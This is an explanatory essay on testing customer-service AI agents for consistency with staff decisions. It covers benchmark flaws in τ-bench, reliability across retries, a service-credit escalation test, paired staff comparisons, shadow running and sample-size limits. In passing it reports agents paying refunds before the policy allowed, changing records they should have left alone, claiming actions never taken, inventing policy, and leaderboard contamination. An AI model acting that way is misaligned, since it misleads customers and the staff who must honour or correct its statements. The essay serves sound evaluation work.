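OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT 5.4, but newer tests are also harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added banking tasks to the τ-bench family in which the agent has to find the rules itself in about 700 linked documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) put the best published results at around 25%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

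Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A demonstration that lets the operator retry until the AI succeeds would make that model look excellent. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so the transcript alone gave little sign of trouble.

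*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Depending on the task, a program checks the agent's actions, their order, its reply, the records that should have changed, and the records that should not have. The sixteen systems tested each passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested whether τ²-bench's scoring could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task they ran the reference solution, near-miss versions of it with one step removed or one detail changed, and an agent that did nothing.

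- On 89 tasks, the scoring judged every version correctly.
- On 33 tasks, it rejected the idle agent but caught only 53% of a task's near-misses on average.
- On 24 airline tasks, the right outcome leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, the idle agent received full marks.

An institution should care about those 23 tasks because a refusal has consequences. On them, an agent that correctly explains why a customer can't cancel gets the same score as one that never replies.

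In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 τ²-bench runs. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11, of which eight were successes scored as failures and three were failures scored as successes. In one of those three runs, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without using the return tool.

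Auditors can also disagree. In one task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations, and the agent upgrades one of them before canceling both. *Soteria* (2026) treats the upgrade as a forbidden workaround that the benchmark wrongly rewarded. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a run with the same two reservation numbers, but call the upgrade "requested" and count all the agent's actions as correct. They object that the benchmark marked the agent wrong for quoting $708 as the cost of the customer's other flights. The benchmark's answer was $1,628, which included the flights the customer was canceling.

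According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the benchmark's latest release contains more than 75 task fixes for the airline and retail desks, so scores from before and after those fixes aren't strictly comparable.

### What the final database leaves out

Even a correct check of the database shows little about how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return an item without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an example of an agent that received full marks without looking up the reservation again to confirm the cancellation.

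Promises are even harder to score by checking the database. If an agent says "a billing specialist will call you by Friday" and never files a ticket, the database looks the same as if it had said nothing. τ²-bench can have a language model judge what the agent said, but Zhang and colleagues found that this judgment doesn't count toward the score in any of the 146 tasks. The ordinary check on messages looks for required text, such as a price, and ignores everything else the agent told the customer.

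A language model used to review transcripts can miss policy violations. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a model as a judge of 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had changed a record that it should have left alone under the policy. The judge passed at least 10 of those 11, even when it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

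A short program did much better at this one job. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred, and caught all 11. But it needed an answer key, which the supplier doesn't have for real customers.

### A service-credit policy under pressure

*τ-bench* customers mostly want something the agent can settle. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes a test in which the customer rejects the company's first offer and demands money. After a service outage, the company's policy sets out a fixed order of remedies:

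1. Confirm what the customer is entitled to and open a ticket.
2. Offer one 30-day extension.
3. If the customer declines, offer one 50% service credit.
4. If the customer declines that too, refund up to $500.

The simulated customer turns down the extension and asks for a refund, so the agent should offer the credit next. Six models each made five attempts with each of three ways of supplying the tools, for 30 trials per method. Skilder, the company that ran the test, sells the third method.

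| How the agent got its tools | Credit offer recorded | No refund before the customer declined the credit | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of all the tools | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| A coordinator that passes work to specialist agents | 14 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, which unlocks tools by role | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The agents had retrieved the policy in every trial, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures. The results also do not show whether the first and third designs perform differently. A score of 20 in 30 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%. These trials were five attempts by each of six models, which provide less information than 30 independent trials would.

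In an easier version, the agent only had to make the first offer, and the main failure was that models described the extension without calling the tool that records it. In a third version, the customer declines both offers and is then due a refund. Agents given the plain list of tools paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 trials, but this never happened when a program enforced the order of steps.

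All three versions end with the agent's tool calls. No member of staff had to decide whether to honor what the agent had offered.

### A paired test with staff

To measure consistency, the supplier can put the same cases to the AI and to the people who normally decide them:

1. Collect cases, each with the account facts and the customer's request.
2. Run each case through a test copy of the front end, and save the replies and tool calls.
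3. Give the same facts to a billing specialist who hasn't seen the AI's reply, and ask for a decision, the reason, and the document it rests on.
4. Compare the two decisions.
5. Show the specialist the AI's reply and ask, "Would you honor this?"
6. Find the cause of each disagreement.

The specialist has to decide before seeing the reply, because people tend to go along with an answer already on the screen. The later question also matters, since staff may accept a waiver they wouldn't have granted themselves. Their answer to that question could be more generous in a test than on a busy day, so the supplier should report both figures.

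The participants should be ordinary specialists, not the managers who wrote the policy. A manager would probably recite the published rule, so the test would measure accuracy again. A second specialist should independently decide some of the cases. If the two disagree on 5% of those cases, no AI can match both of them, and the supplier has a problem that changing the AI won't solve.

For late fees, a small test might come out like this:

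| Kind of account | Cases | AI | Billing staff | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in time, no earlier waiver, no payment plan | 10 | Waive | Waive | 10 |
| The same, but on a payment plan | 10 | Waive | Refuse | 0 |
| Waiver in the past 12 months | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | 10 |
| Asked after 30 days | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | 10 |

The second row reveals a conflict between the website and the memo. The AI followed the website every time and the staff refused every time, and the specialists gave the memo as their reason. The supplier can now resolve the contradiction before any customer loses money. Replaying the encoded rule over past requests might have found the same pattern with less effort, but it wouldn't have tested what the AI tells people.

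A tester who knew only the published rule would have had no reason to try payment plans. The supplier should therefore vary every field specialists see on their screens, including fields that aren't in the rule. A random sample could miss the problem. If payment-plan customers make 4% of waiver requests, a random sample of 50 has a 13% chance of containing none of their requests.

Consistency across the 40 cases is 75%, but only because a quarter of them involve payment plans. To estimate the rate for real customers, the supplier has to weight each row by its share of actual requests. If payment plans make up 4% of requests and the other rows agree fully, the weighted consistency is 96%.

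### Sorting disagreements by cause

| Cause | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Outdated source text | The AI's answer matches an old page |
| Invented policy | No document, old or new, supports the AI's answer |
| False report of action | The AI says it acted, but the tool call is missing or failed |
| Missing handoff | The AI promises staff action, but no queue has the case |
| Different rule in practice | The AI follows the published rule, and staff cite something else |
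| Staff error | A second specialist sides with the AI |

Some disagreements have two causes. The tester should record both, because fixing one will leave the other in place.

It helps if the supplier's tester always compares the AI's reply with the published rule first. If the reply breaks that rule, the AI, its documents or its tools need repair, whatever the staff decided. Similarly, for failed runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) had models check whether the agent had broken the written policy before they considered whether the benchmark was at fault.

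### Following promises to the end

The supplier can rule out some promises by checking them against the AI's tools, but it has to follow others through to see whether they are kept. For example, a specialist's decision on paper doesn't show whether a promised call will come.

Before launch, employees can pose as customers, using accounts that billing can't distinguish from real ones. Suppose they collect 50 callback promises from the AI, some on the day after the monthly bills go out. If telephone records show that 46 calls came on time, the supplier kept 92% of those promises. When the AI promises to waive a fee, the testers should also check the next two bills to confirm that the fee was removed.

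This is slow, so it suits a sample, but it is the only part of the test that requires the back office to act.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the supplier tests 300 independent cases, drawn at random from the requests it expects, and finds no mismatch. The true rate may still be about 1%. To see why, let *p* be the rate of mismatches. The chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

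(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Cases with no mismatch | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a 1% mismatch rate, a supplier's AI that makes 1,000 consequential statements a day would contradict staff about ten times a day. One mismatch in the 300 cases raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%.

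The cases also have to be independent. Sixty versions each of five requests make 300 conversations, but they reveal little about a sixth kind of request. Similarly, if one specialist decides every case, the results reveal little about how colleagues would decide, because they may apply the rules differently.

Staff time limits how many cases can be tested. If a specialist needs ten minutes per case and costs $50 an hour, 300 cases take 50 hours and cost $2,500. That seems reasonable for a system that will serve every customer, but testing 3,000 cases would cost $25,000.

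### Boundaries, wording and new rules

A random sample contains few of the cases most likely to cause disputes, so the supplier should add some deliberately and report them separately. For the late fee, it could test requests made on days 29, 30 and 31, and one made exactly 12 months after an earlier waiver. It could also test a bill that arrived a week after its printed date, in case staff count the days from its arrival.

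Each case also needs several wordings. One customer might write "pls remove late fee" and another might send three paragraphs about a bereavement and mention the fee at the end. Some versions should include a polite request for an exception after a refusal. A sensible standard is to pass a case only if the AI reaches the right decision in every version, much as pass^k requires success in every attempt.

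The supplier should test policy changes too. Suppose it plans to cut the waiver period from 30 days to 20 on June 1. In the test copy, it can set the date ahead and submit requests about bills from both May and June. The AI, the gate and the staff should all switch on the same day and apply the same rule to May bills. If the AI tells customers they have 20 days while specialists still allow 30, some customers will lose waivers they could have gotten by telephone.

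### Shadow running and pilots

In shadow running, the AI drafts a reply to each real inquiry while staff answer the customer as usual. Nobody sends the draft, and any call the AI makes that would change data goes to a copy of the database. The supplier can then test the AI on customers' real wording and the real mix of cases. This takes little extra staff time because specialists are deciding those cases anyway. The specialists must not see the drafts, for the same reason as in the paired test.

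The comparison works best for the first decision in a conversation. After that, the customer is responding to the specialist, so the AI is drafting replies for a conversation the specialist has shaped. Shadow running also can't test whether the institution keeps the AI's promises, because the customer never receives them. A small live release can, with the AI answering perhaps one customer in twenty and an employee checking every promise before its deadline.

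Public institutions have published results from pilots, but the figures tend to measure something other than consistency. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using information from the government's website, with 1,000 invited users and reported the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of the users surveyed found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but GDS concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

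The service deserves credit for reporting the shortfall in accuracy. But measures of usefulness and accuracy don't show whether a caseworker would have made the decision the chatbot led someone to expect. To check this, the service could have given staff in the relevant departments a sample of users' questions, with the necessary facts, and compared their answers with the chatbot's.

### When to release and when to test again

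A single pass mark for all statements makes little sense, because a wrong closing time costs a customer far less than a false promise not to cut off the power. The supplier can instead limit the expected harm per statement, which is the rate of mismatches times the harm each one does. With an invented limit of 40 cents, the requirements would be:

| Statement | Harm if the supplier doesn't honor it | Highest acceptable rate | Cases needed, with no mismatch |
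|---|---|---|---|
| "Billing is open until 6 p.m." | $5 | 8% | 36 |
| "I've waived your fee." | $40 | 1% | About 300 |
| "We won't disconnect you this month." | $1,000 | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

The harm should include what the customer loses, not only what the supplier pays. Few suppliers could test 7,500 cases of the last kind, so the AI shouldn't make that promise in its own words. A program could check for a hold on disconnection and send a fixed sentence, or staff could handle the request. (The supplier may also want a stricter limit for opening hours, because customers who catch small errors stop believing the rest.)

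The limits should apply to each group of customers as well as to the total. The late-fee test scored 96% overall, but billing would reverse every waiver the AI gave to someone on a payment plan.

The supplier has to test again whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the documents, the tools or the published rules. It should keep one set of cases fixed to check whether a new release has broken something that used to work. It also needs fresh cases each time, because developers gradually adjust a system to the cases they know. Sometimes the test cases end up in the system. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples given to the agent included some of the test tasks.

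A new staff memo should also trigger a retest, even though the AI has not changed. If billing had been required to run the 40 late-fee cases before its memo took effect, the supplier would have seen ten new disagreements that day.
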